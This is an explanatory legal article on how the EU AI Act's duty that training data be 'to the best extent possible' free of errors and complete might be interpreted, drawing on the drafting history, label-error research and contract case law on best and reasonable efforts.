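# Best-efforts duties and AI training data: how courts and regulators interpret them

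## The duty and where it comes from

The Artificial Intelligence Act, published in July 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI, and it regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses, places light duties or none on most systems, and sets detailed requirements that "high-risk" systems must meet before anyone may sell them. Article 10(3) requires the data sets behind a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose.

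Laws and contracts often soften a demand in this way, with phrases such as "best efforts" or "reasonable steps". This makes it a qualified duty. Nobody can assemble a large data set without a single mistake, so a qualified duty is more realistic than an absolute one. But a company that reads Article 10(3) cannot tell from the words alone how many mistakes it may leave in, or how much time and money it must spend finding them.

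### What the words cover

Article 10(3) applies to training, validation and testing data sets. For a system that looks for fractures on X-rays, the training data are the thousands of images from which the model learns, each labelled "fracture" or "no fracture". Validation data help the developer adjust the learning process and choose between versions of the model. Testing data are kept out of development until the end, when they give an independent estimate of how the finished system will perform. A wrong label in the training data teaches the model something false, while one in the testing data makes the system look better or worse than it is. The current text, set out in *Article 10* on the European Commission's help site for the Act, also covers high-risk systems that involve no model training, but for these it applies only to the testing data.

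An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, which include screening job applicants and scoring a person's creditworthiness. Lawyers call the systems on this list stand-alone. The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift, or is itself a product such as a medical device, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. The fracture detector would normally be high-risk by this second route.

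The duty rests on the provider. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the system. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 67* reproduces this definition in an annotated edition of the law. The provider of the fracture detector is therefore the company whose name is on it, not the hospital that buys it. This holds even if a contractor built the model and another firm made the labelling mistakes.

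Under the Act, "intended purpose" is the use that the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the sales material. The provider therefore helps set the standard that its data must meet. If a company sells its detector for adult wrists, the data need not include children, but the same data set is incomplete if the company promises in a brochure that the detector works for patients of all ages.

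In Article 10(3), the phrase "to the best extent possible" qualifies only the requirements that data be free of errors and complete. It comes after "relevant" and "sufficiently representative" and does not apply to them. Recital 67 confirms this, because it refers to the requirement that data be "to the best extent possible complete and free of errors" and applies the phrase to nothing else. "Relevant" has no qualifier. "Sufficiently" lowers the level of representativeness that the data must reach, but it does not excuse a provider who tries hard and still misses that level. The next sentence of the article requires data sets to have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. A provider may meet all these criteria with a combination of data sets, so images from a second hospital can fill a gap in the first hospital's collection.

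Summaries of the rule tend to omit the best-efforts qualifier. The European Commission's own summary, printed above the legal text and marked as non-binding, says data must be "relevant, representative, and free of errors". Read without the legal text, it describes a duty that the EU considered but dropped.

### How the wording changed between 2021 and 2024

The Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Its version of Article 10(3) required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", without qualification. In the matching recital, the Commission wrote that data should be "sufficiently" relevant, representative and so on, in view of the system's intended purpose. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties of their own, so the proposal's binding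 part contained the stricter standard.

Critics doubted that anyone could enforce a requirement that data sets be free of errors and complete. An authority that applied it literally would have found almost every provider in breach, because any large collection of real records contains typing mistakes, missing entries and labels on which competent people disagree. In January 2022 France held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate EU laws, and circulated a redraft. This redraft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), inserted the words "to the best extent possible". According to the covering note, data sets "can never be completely free of errors", so the requirement is to come as close to that as possible. The note mentions only errors, but in the article the new words also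 covered completeness.

In the same redraft, the French Presidency moved a reference to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", meaning what accepted technical knowledge and practice make achievable, from the article on risk management to Article 8. The reference then applied to every requirement for high-risk systems, including the data duty. The Presidency also acknowledged that some of the requirements can conflict and may force trade-offs, for instance between privacy and fairness. A provider who collects less personal data to protect privacy may have too little data about a minority group for its system to be accurate for that group.

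The Council settled its negotiating position at the end of the year. In the November version of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the Czech Presidency described the data requirements as an example of duties that it had made "more technically feasible and less burdensome". The recital on data said that data sets should be "as free of errors and complete as possible", and it now listed what to consider, in a proportionate manner, when judging this: technical feasibility, the state of the art, the availability of data and the risk management measures that deal with remaining shortcomings.

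The European Parliament chose different wording in June 2023. Its amendments, as quoted by the law firm Baker Botts, required data sets and their labels to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible. Parliament and the Council then had to agree on one text, and they kept the Council's wording on errors.

| Version | Representative | Errors | Completeness |
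|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "representative" | "free of errors" | "complete" |
| Council Presidency, January 2022 | "representative" | free of errors "to the best extent possible" | complete to the best extent possible |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "sufficiently representative" | "appropriately vetted for errors" | as complete as possible |
| Final Act, 2024 | "sufficiently representative" | free of errors "to the best extent possible" | complete to the best extent possible, for the intended purpose |

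Given this history, a court could not sensibly hold that a single wrong label breaches Article 10(3), since the Council added the qualifier to prevent that result and gave its reason in writing. The removal of Parliament's phrase is harder to interpret. "Vetted" describes an activity, and the final words describe a condition of the data. A provider might have reviewers check 100,000 labels, learn that 3,000 are wrong, and sell the system without correcting them. It would have vetted its data, perhaps even appropriately, but the data would plainly not be as free of errors as they could be. On this comparison, the final text demands more than Parliament's did. But the Act gives no reason for the choice, which may have been only a compromise over wording.

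The final Act also dropped the Council's list of limits, and its recital 67 mentions neither proportionality nor the availability of data. The legislators seem more likely to have found the list superfluous, at least for technical feasibility, than to have rejected the limits because they wanted a stricter duty. Article 8 still makes the state of the art relevant to every requirement, and the word "possible" already raises the question of feasibility. The texts give much less help on cost, since even the Council's list did not expressly mention money and would have covered it only through proportionality.

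Recital 67 also places labels within the duty, so a provider cannot defend wrong labels by showing that the images were perfect. Under the recital, the requirement of complete and error-free data "should not affect" the use of privacy techniques in developing and testing AI systems. Such techniques often involve damaging data on purpose. A developer may delete exact birth dates or add small random changes to the figures so that nobody can recognise a patient, and without the recital these alterations would look like gaps and errors. The recital allows providers to rely on outside firms that offer certified compliance services, including checks on the integrity of data sets, but only as far as the provider actually meets the Act's data requirements. The provider therefore keeps the duty, though a certificate may be useful evidence.

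### Effort or outcome

Lawyers in France and other countries with a civil code often divide duties into obligations of means and obligations of result. A doctor usually has an obligation of means. She must treat the patient with proper care and skill, but she has not breached her duty if the patient stays ill despite proper treatment. A carrier of goods has an obligation of result, so it is in breach if a crate arrives smashed, however carefully its driver drove, unless a recognised excuse such as a natural disaster applies. The crate's owner can therefore rely on the damage as evidence, while the patient has to show where the treatment fell short.

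Article 10(3) contains both obligations of result and obligations of means. Relevance is an obligation of result, so a provider that trains a wrist-fracture detector on chest X-rays breaches it, however carefully it collected them. The requirement that data be "sufficiently representative" is also an obligation of result, but with a lower bar. Freedom from errors and completeness are obligations of means, because a provider can fall short of them and still comply.

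Article 10(3) imposes an unusually demanding obligation of means. The law compares a doctor with a competent colleague, whereas Article 10(3) compares the provider's data with the best data possible. An error in the data does not prove a breach, but one that the provider could have found and corrected may well do so, even if the provider worked hard on the rest. How far this goes depends on what "possible" includes. On a strict view it covers everything technically achievable, so a provider that could have paid for a third round of label checks should have done so. On a milder view it covers what makes sense given the cost of the checks and the harm the errors could do. The word "best" supports the strict view, and the reference to proportionality in the Council's 2022 recital supports the milder one, but neither is decisive.

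In 2026 the legislators rewrote Article 4 of the Act, under which companies must help their staff understand AI. The new version, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires companies to take measures that support this understanding but states that they need not guarantee any specific level of it. This makes it an explicit obligation of means. The same amending regulation also changed Article 10 but left paragraph 3 as it was, with no such disclaimer. This is only weak evidence for a stricter reading of paragraph 3, since most of the changes to Article 10 were minor adjustments made after the rules on sensitive personal data moved to a new Article 4a.

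### When the duty applies

The Act has been in force since 2024, but its parts take effect at different times. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026) postponed them. According to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, one reason was that the technical standards meant to guide providers were late. Article 10(3) now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in regulated products.

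Some systems will be exempt from the duty for longer, or permanently. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Article 10 does not apply directly to AI in machinery, cars or aircraft, which the Act leaves to the safety laws for those products. For other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection. In those areas it may limit individual requirements of the Act, including the data rules. The Commission could therefore narrow Article 10(3) for medical AI before the duty starts to apply.

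As a result, no court has interpreted Article 10(3) and no authority has enforced it. Its meaning has to come from comparable duties that judges and regulators have already applied. The most similar wording is in contracts and older statutes, and courts have decades of decisions on what "best efforts", "possible" and "practicable" mean there. Data protection law is closest in subject because it already obliges companies to keep personal data accurate. Negligence and product liability law show what happens when bad data injure someone and the developer says it did all it could.

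## What counts as an error in a data set

The AI Act does not define "error". The word ordinarily means a record that does not match the facts, such as a mistyped age, but data can also undermine a system when every record is true. Article 10 covers some of these problems under terms other than "free of errors". This matters legally because the best-efforts qualifier applies only to the requirements that data be error-free and complete.

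### Seven kinds of bad data

The table sorts common problems by the provision that most naturally covers them.

| Problem | Example | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | An X-ray of a broken wrist with the label "no fracture" | "free of errors" |
| Wrong measurement | A patient's age entered as 7 instead of 70 | "free of errors" |
| Duplicate or corrupted record | One X-ray in both training and testing data; an image file that no longer opens | Duplicate: "appropriate statistical properties". Corrupted: "free of errors" or "complete" |
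| Missing value | No entry for the patient's age | "complete" |
| Outdated fact | A salary that was right three years ago | "free of errors", if the system needs current facts |
| Planted item | An image that an attacker slipped into the collection | Article 15(5), and "free of errors" if the item is false |
| True record of a biased decision | A bank's past refusals of loans to women | Article 10(2)(f) and (g) |

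Duplicates are the least obvious kind of error. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Researchers use this collection to train and test software that sorts documents into 16 types, such as letters, invoices and CVs. About 35.2% of the test pages had a copy or near-copy among the training pages, counting the same form filled in differently as a near-copy. These pages are not false, but a model can score well on them by recognising pages it has already seen. Without the duplicates, the accuracy of a simple text classifier fell from 88.9% to 84.7%. The word "appropriate" leaves some room for judgement, but the best-efforts qualifier does not apply to it.

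A missing value is easy to spot but hard to interpret, since a blank in a medical record may mean that a reading was normal or that nobody took it. "Complete" is also ambiguous when applied to a whole data set. A data set might be complete if it holds one fact about everybody, every fact about one person, or every fact about everybody. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) criticised the unqualified wording of the Act's draft partly because of this ambiguity. The final wording answers part of the objection by tying completeness to the intended purpose.

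Kretschmer and colleagues also pointed out that a perfect data set goes out of date as the world changes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, expressly requires personal data to be kept up to date. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, compared the GDPR with the AI Act and listed no matching rule in the AI Act. The gap is smaller than their comparison suggests, because Article 10(2)(c) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, names "updating" among the operations that a provider's data practices must cover. An old salary is also an error in a data set for a system that needs the current one.

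The Act treats planted items mainly as a security problem. Article 15(5), which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces, requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against "data poisoning", meaning attempts to manipulate the training data. An attacker can do this without false records. For example, if many genuine images of healthy wrists all carry the same small mark, a model could learn to treat the mark as a sign of health.

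Records of biased decisions are harder to classify. If a bank's archive accurately shows that it refused a woman a loan in 2009, "free of errors" gives no reason to delete the entry, even if the refusal was biased. The provider must instead examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. But if a developer uses the refusal as a label meaning "would not have repaid", the label may well be wrong even though the record is accurate, since nobody observed whether she would have repaid. Article 10(2)(d) requires providers to formulate such assumptions about what the data measure.

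It is unclear what counts as an error when a model learns from unlabeled data. A false claim on a web page may be fine for training a spelling checker, because it still shows how people write, but it is an error in the data behind a medical adviser. *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2022 workshop paper by Liza, also finds the meaning of "error" unclear for such data and argues that the Act should define errors that people can count.

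### The same data for different uses

Errors have to be judged against some standard, and the intended purpose is the only one Article 10 provides, even though the phrase "in view of the intended purpose" could grammatically apply to "complete" alone.

The error rate for the tobacco pages depends on what the software is meant to do. Larson and Leach found that 31.3% of the 25,000 pages labeled "letter" had the wrong label, and 3,253 of those pages were memos. These labels would be of little use to a company that wants software to separate letters from memos. If the company only wants to separate correspondence from other documents, confusing letters with memos doesn't matter, and the error rate falls to about 18%. The labels are good for software that only picks out CVs, because 1.5% of the pages under that label were wrong and the reviewers moved just 16 pages to it from other labels.

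Even deliberately false data can be harmless for a given use. Larson and Leach replaced the birth dates, home addresses and social security numbers on 445 CVs with invented ones, and a classifier sorted every CV as it had before. But an invented birth date would be a serious error in a system that checks whether applicants are old enough for a job.

An error count also does not show how the errors are distributed. Kretschmer and colleagues distinguish errors that are unrelated to the outcome from errors that are correlated with it. Random lens flare in photographs makes a system less precise, which may be tolerable if the system only advises a person but not if it steers a car. Data collected only at certain hours leave out everyone who was offline then, which biases the results, and more data of the same kind will not correct the bias. A fracture data set with 1% wrong labels, all for elderly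 patients, may therefore be worse than one with 3% wrong labels scattered at random.

### How developers find errors

The simplest checks apply fixed rules. *Data quality*, an engineering guide based on Article 10(3), recommends searching for duplicates, outliers, inconsistent formats and impossible values such as negative ages. These checks cannot catch false values that look plausible, so the guide also advises comparing a sample with verified sources or expert judgement.

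That comparison becomes an audit if the developer draws the sample at random. Suppose experts recheck 1,000 X-rays and find 30 wrong labels. The estimated error rate *p* is 3%, and the usual 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the sample size, which gives a range of 1.9% to 4.1%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 audits. A sample of 4,000 would halve the margin of error. If the experts find no errors in 1,000 images, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so a sample cannot prove that the rest of the data is free of errors.

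The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. Larson's team had earlier checked 16,000 of the tobacco pages and estimated an error rate of 8.1%, plus or minus about 0.4 points. A later review of every training page, counted in the same way, found 8.97%. Larson and Leach suggest that reviewers who see a whole category notice more borderline pages, and that some patterns appear only across many documents. For instance, press releases appeared under two different labels.

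Where no verified source exists, developers can compare the labels that different people, called annotators, assign to the same data. *Text Annotation Handbook* (Stollenwerk, 2023) describes a procedure in which two people label each document separately and the whole group then settles the conflicts. The share of matching labels is a misleading measure because people also agree by chance. If two doctors each call 10% of wrists broken, they would agree on 82% of the images just by guessing at those rates. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the doctors actually agree on 95% of the images, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.72. Larson and Leach measured 0.74 on 1,500 pages with a version of kappa for several annotators, and researchers conventionally call a value in this range substantial.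 High agreement is only indirect evidence of quality, since annotators who share a misunderstanding also agree.

Confident learning, described in Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang's *Confident Learning* (2019), is a way to flag suspect labels automatically. It starts with a model's predicted probability of each label for each example. The model must not have trained on the examples it predicts, so a developer might split the X-rays into five parts, train on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until every part has been predicted.

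The developer then sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability that the model assigns to that label on images that carry it. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 for "fracture" and 0.90 for "no fracture". An image labelled "no fracture" with a predicted fracture probability of 0.75 passes the fracture threshold, so it counts as a probable mistake. An image with a fracture probability of 0.40 passes neither threshold, so the method does not count it. If an image passes several thresholds, the method picks the most probable label. Separate thresholds prevent the method from favouring a label about which the model is generally overconfident.

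These counts form a table of given labels against probable true ones, which the developer uses to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong. Finally, the developer ranks the suspect labels and either removes those most likely to be wrong or sends them to human reviewers. The method rests on the assumption that mistakes depend on the true category and not on the individual image. Fractures do not fit this assumption well, since annotators miss a hairline crack more often than an obvious break. The model making the predictions was also trained on the labels being checked, so most of those labels have to be right.

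### Measured error rates

The best-known measurement, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), applied this method to ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Five paid online workers then judged each flagged example, or a sample of the flagged examples in the two largest sets. An example counted as wrong if fewer than three workers confirmed its label. The average error rate was 3.3%. It ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% for QuickDraw (quick sketches), and was 5.8% for ImageNet (photographs). These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the examples that the method had not flagged.

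Larson and Leach checked all 400,000 pages of the tobacco collection. It had come without definitions of its 16 types, so they wrote criteria, and seven student volunteers spent about two years comparing the pages with them. The project lead reviewed every page that a student had rejected or doubted and a sample of the accepted ones. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Of all the pages, 5.2% fitted none of the types, 3.8% belonged to another type, and 1.5% belonged to more than one. The error rate depends partly on criteria written after the pages were labelled, and it comes from one old archive, so it does not predict the rate in hospital or credit data.

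The full review also let Larson and Leach test confident learning against known answers. They ran it with eleven models on the 40,000 test pages, where the reviewers had found 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. The method estimated the rate at between 2.0% and 6.0%, and it flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels. The most accurate model found the fewest because it had learned the archive's mistakes. The errors in this archive are unusually systematic, and the method may do better on scattered errors. Still, a provider that relies on automatic flagging alone could report a low error rate because its model has learned the errors.

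A high test score does not show that the labels are correct either. The best published result on the tobacco pages is 98.8% agreement with the labels, but more than a tenth of those labels are wrong, so the model must have reproduced most of the mistakes.

### Why nobody reaches zero

Some examples have no single correct label. In the 2021 study, Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 2,916 label errors in ImageNet, but a majority of the online workers who checked them agreed on the suggested replacement for only 1,428. For the others, the workers saw both labels in the picture, saw neither, or reached no majority. Even a unanimous correction was sometimes wrong. The workers were not specialists, but expertise does not remove the problem, since the same person may label the same text differently on another day, as Stollenwerk notes.

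Cleaning can also remove correctly labelled examples. On average, 49% of the examples that confident learning flagged in the 2021 study had a correct label. Some were just unusual, like a photograph of an aeroplane taken from inside its cockpit. A developer who deleted every flagged example would have lost many of these unusual but correct ones. In medicine, they may be the rare injuries that doctors most need help with. In a data set for fracture detection, for example, a model would be likely to flag a genuine break that looks odd.

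Deleting mislabeled data puts "free of errors" in conflict with "complete". When Larson and Leach deleted every test page with a wrong or doubtful label, 35,280 of 40,000 pages remained. They lost nearly a third of the letters but under 2% of the CVs. Correcting labels where possible kept another 1,166 pages. The same simple text classifier scored 93.0% after deletion and 91.2% with the corrected pages included, so deletion had removed harder cases and made the system look better than it was.

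Making a data set more complete can also introduce errors. If a developer fills in a missing age with the average age of all patients, the record becomes complete but very probably false. Article 10 does not rank the two requirements. It requires providers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them, which suggests that deleting examples without recording it is the worst solution. A provider would be safer correcting labels that have a clear answer, marking the doubtful ones as doubtful, and recording how many examples of each kind it removed.

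### What practitioners do now

Wang and colleagues surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine learning products, from labellers to managers. They recruited respondents in late 2024, well before the data duty applies, and left legal compliance out of the questionnaire so that people would feel free to describe what they really do. The most common data quality practice, reported by about 66%, was filling in missing values, which replaces gaps with guesses. Half said they verify data for accuracy, but many checks are partial because respondents consider full ones too costly. Among unsolved problems, 43% named missing critical values and 33% named incorrect values. Respondents passed the survey on to colleagues, and nearly a third worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees, so the percentages are only a rough guide to smaller firms.

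*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026), a related study from the same university, reports interviews with 14 practitioners, ten working on data and models and four in legal or compliance roles. Participants knew the GDPR much better than the AI Act. Data passed through several teams, and one participant said that by the end "no one really knows who validated what". Those who first handled the data often did not know which details mattered to the model, so they could not write sensible checks. None of the organisations had a unified tool for the bias tests that Article 10 calls for. There was rarely a clear threshold for deciding whether a remedy for bias had worked, though the delayed technical standards might provide one.

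Fourteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they explain why errors survive in firms that care about them. Delivery deadlines leave less time for work on data quality, and performance reviews seldom reward it. One engineer's team traced the path of its data only when something went wrong, and even then incompletely. By then a developer may be unable to show which errors it looked for and which it could have found, and compliance with an obligation of means depends on both.

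## How courts measure best and reasonable efforts in contracts

Companies have promised in contracts to make an effort for more than a century, and courts have often had to decide whether a party tried hard enough. Their decisions do not bind a court interpreting the AI Act, because they concern private agreements rather than legislation. But the judges had to work out how much money and trouble a duty to try can require, which Article 10(3) leaves open.

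### A general definition

The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a set of model rules from an intergovernmental institute in Rome, contain the most general definition of best efforts. They bind parties who choose them, and arbitrators sometimes consult them in other cases. Article 5.1.4 distinguishes a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts (an obligation of means). A party that owes best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances. A court would therefore compare a maker of medical software with other makers of medical software.

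Contracts are often unclear about which kind of duty they create, so Article 5.1.5 lists factors that help to decide, including the wording, the price and other terms, the risk normally involved in reaching the result, and the other party's influence over the performance. If a hospital pays a firm a high fee to label 50,000 X-rays and the firm promises to "deliver correct labels", the fee and the wording suggest a duty of result. But even careful radiologists miss some hairline cracks, which suggests a duty of effort, as would blurred images supplied by the hospital. The price factor is hard to apply to the AI Act, because the patients and job applicants whom Article 10(3) protects usually have no contract with the provider.

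### Endeavours in English law

English judges have described the duty in more detail. In IBM v Rockware Glass, a Court of Appeal case reported in 1980, IBM had agreed to buy land if it obtained planning permission, and had promised its "best endeavours" to obtain it. The local council refused, and IBM did not appeal to the government minister. The court held that IBM had to do what a prudent, determined and reasonable owner would do in its own interests to get the permission, including appealing if an appeal had a reasonable chance of success. A company that has lost interest in a deal must therefore still act as if it wanted the result. For data, the equivalent would be a developer whose own patients will depend on the fracture detector.

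Rhodia v Huntsman, a 2007 High Court case, concerned the weaker phrase "reasonable endeavours". Rhodia had sold Huntsman a chemicals business that relied on an energy supply contract, and the supplier had to consent before Huntsman could take Rhodia's place. The supplier wanted a guarantee, which Huntsman would not give. The judge thought that reasonable endeavours probably require a party to take only one reasonable course, while best endeavours probably require it to take all of them. If a developer could search for duplicates, flag suspect labels automatically and ask experts to recheck a sample, one of these checks might meet the weaker duty, but the stronger duty would require all three. Huntsman lost for a different reason. The contract listed a direct commitment to the supplier among the required steps, so Huntsman had to make one even against its own commercial interest.

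Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport (Court of Appeal, 2012) shows that a best-endeavours duty can require a party to lose money. The airport had promised its best endeavours to promote the airline's low-cost flights. For years it handled early and late flights outside its normal opening hours, then stopped at a week's notice because they were costing it too much. Two of the three judges found a breach, reasoning that the airport could not refuse these flights merely because it lost money on them, since the airline's business model depended on them. One of the two added that the airport might not have to continue if it became clear that the airline could never fly profitably from Blackpool. He said that how far a party may consider its own finances depends on the nature and terms of the contract.

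The UK Supreme Court added a different limit in *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024). MUR had agreed to ship goods for RTI, and the contract excused either side from performing if an event beyond its control could not "be overcome by reasonable endeavors". The contract required payment in US dollars, and RTI's parent company came under American sanctions in April 2018 (Lewis, *It's My Charterparty and I'll Cry If I Want To*). RTI offered to pay in euros and, according to Hausfeld's *When push comes to shove* (2024), to bear the cost of converting them. MUR refused and suspended its shipments. The court ruled unanimously for MUR, holding that reasonable endeavours do not oblige a party to accept something other than what the contract promised, even if the substitute would achieve the same result and do no harm (Gatehouse Chambers, *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV*, 2024).

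The judgment measures effort against the performance the parties agreed. If a contract requires two radiologists to check every label, the supplier cannot insist that the buyer accept automatic checks, however accurate. This reasoning is less useful for Article 10(3), which sets an aim but does not prescribe a method.

### Profit and proof in American law

The leading American case on how much weight a party that owes best efforts may give its own profit is Bloor v Falstaff Brewing, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1979. Falstaff had bought the Ballantine beer brands for $4 million and a royalty of 50 cents a barrel, and had promised its best efforts to maintain a high volume of sales. A new owner then took control of Falstaff and cut Ballantine's advertising from $1 million a year to $115,000. Falstaff became profitable again, but Ballantine's sales and the royalties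 on them collapsed. The court held that Falstaff did not have to spend itself into bankruptcy and could give reasonable weight to its own interests, but could not pursue profit above all else without fair regard for Ballantine's volume.

The court also shifted the burden of proof to Falstaff once the seller's side had shown that Falstaff did not care about the volume of sales. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant to promote sales without financial disaster. A developer in Falstaff's position would have to show which label checks it considered and why it could not afford them, not just state that they were expensive.

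In Williams v Energy Transfer (2017), the pipeline company Energy Transfer had agreed to merge with its competitor Williams, but only if Energy Transfer's law firm could advise that the deal was tax-free. Energy prices fell, the deal became unattractive to Energy Transfer, and the law firm concluded that it could not give the advice. The Delaware Supreme Court read the efforts clauses as duties to take "all reasonable steps" to solve problems and complete the deal, so it was not enough for Energy Transfer to avoid sabotaging it.

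The majority also held that a party in breach must prove that its breach did not materially contribute to the failure. According to Justia's *Williams Companies, Inc. v. Energy Transfer Equity, L.P* (2017), Energy Transfer met that burden and won despite the stricter reading, because on the facts found at trial its inaction had not influenced the law firm. This rule would help a hospital that bought a faulty fracture detector, because the hospital can rarely trace a wrong result to a particular label, and the developer is better placed to show that the checks it skipped would have changed nothing.

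### Whether "best" demands more than "reasonable"

Lawyers who negotiate company sales generally assume that the choice of phrase affects the duty. In a ranking by a committee of the American Bar Association, best efforts require a party to do essentially everything in its power. Reasonable efforts require nothing beyond what is typical in the circumstances, and commercially reasonable efforts require nothing commercially harmful, such as large unexpected spending. Chief Justice Strine, dissenting in Williams, likewise wrote that a promise of best efforts could lead to "extreme measures", and that commercially reasonable efforts were a strong but slightly more limited alternative. When parties use different phrases in the same contract, it is natural to suppose that they meant different things.

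Courts have mostly declined to follow the ranking. In *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018), the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, surveyed the case law and commentary and found little support for it. The majority in *Williams* had interpreted "commercially reasonable" and "reasonable best" efforts without distinguishing between them. Strine himself, as a trial judge, had adopted another court's remark that best efforts are subject to a test of reasonableness and "cannot mean everything possible under the sun". Kenneth Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, has argued that courts should apply one standard of reasonable efforts whatever the phrase. Judges can decide whether a step was reasonable much more easily than they can distinguish between degrees of reasonableness.

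The English and Delaware approaches differ less over strong phrases than over weak ones. On the English view, a party that owes only reasonable endeavours may stop after one sensible attempt, but in Delaware even commercially reasonable efforts can mean all reasonable steps. Under either approach, a party that owes best efforts must take every reasonable step but need not ruin itself. If courts applied that standard to Article 10(3), a provider could not run only the check it prefers. But the cases do not support reading the provision to require everything technically achievable, whatever the cost. The main remaining argument for that reading is that the Act uses the word "possible", which these contracts did not use to define the effort required.

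### A drug maker's neglected data

The Akorn dispute is the closest contract law comes to a case about training data, because the company neglected the control of its data. In April 2017 the German health company Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic injections and eye drops, for $4.75 billion including debt. Akorn promised to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to carry on its business in the ordinary course, in all material respects, until the deal closed, which could take a year or more.

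For a drug company, the ordinary course of business includes looking after test data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on results that companies submit, so a company must be able to prove where its data came from and that they are authentic. Each entry must be accurate, recorded when the work is done, and traceable to the person who made it. Laboratories must record failed tests as well as successful ones. They may not repeat a test until it passes and keep only the passing result, a practice the industry calls "testing into compliance".

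Akorn knew it fell far short. In December 2016 a consultant reported seven critical faults at its plant in Decatur, Illinois. Any employee there could add, change or delete electronic data, and the company had not used the software function that would have shown who did so. The consultant had assessed more than 120 drug companies, all of which had problems, and ranked Akorn among the three worst.

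After signing the deal, Akorn did less to protect data integrity. Managers replaced full audits at four sites with "verification" audits, which checked progress on old findings and could not turn up new ones. They also ended the consultant's work. The IT department refused to provide resources for data integrity, and one executive wrote that such changes were "not actionable in 2017". The head of quality had a data plan prepared for Decatur because he wanted a document to show the FDA, but he reassured the IT department that the plan did not commit it to any near-term work.

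In August 2017 the same head of quality sent the FDA a response about an antibiotic that relied on fabricated data, and the judge was convinced that he knew the data were fabricated. That autumn, Fresenius received anonymous letters from a whistleblower. Akorn had its merger lawyers shadow Fresenius's investigation and did not conduct its own. Akorn began serious repairs only in March 2018, after Fresenius's investigation had led Akorn to discover the false response. Akorn estimated that the repairs would take three years. Fresenius terminated the agreement in April, and Akorn sued to force Fresenius to complete the purchase.

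The court asked what a generic drug company operating in the ordinary course would have done, and whether Akorn had taken all reasonable steps to do it. The table lists the court's answers alongside the closest equivalents in a training data project.

| Akorn's conduct | Breach? | Equivalent for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped full audits and checked only old findings | Yes | Rechecking known label errors but no longer sampling for new ones |
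| Refused resources to repair known faults | Yes | Postponing the correction of known errors until after the launch |
| Sent the regulator fabricated data | Yes | Reporting invented audit results |
| Chose not to investigate the whistleblower's letters itself | Yes | Ignoring a report that annotators guess at labels |
| Lost a laboratory instrument's database and its backup | No | Losing records in an accident that the developer could not control |

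The lost database shows the purpose of the efforts wording. The loss was not an ordinary event, so an unqualified promise to operate normally might have made Akorn liable. The judge found that the deletion was unexpected and outside Akorn's control, which is typical of the situations efforts clauses cover. He thought Akorn's neglect might have created the conditions for the loss, but there was too little evidence to conclude that it had. In the other four situations, managers had made a conscious choice.

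Akorn argued that only a breach going to the root of the contract could count. The judge read "in all material respects" as a lower bar that excludes only small, nitpicking complaints, and Akorn's breaches easily met it. Because of them, Akorn lost a full year of repair work, a third of the time it thought the repairs needed. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in December 2018 (*Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*).

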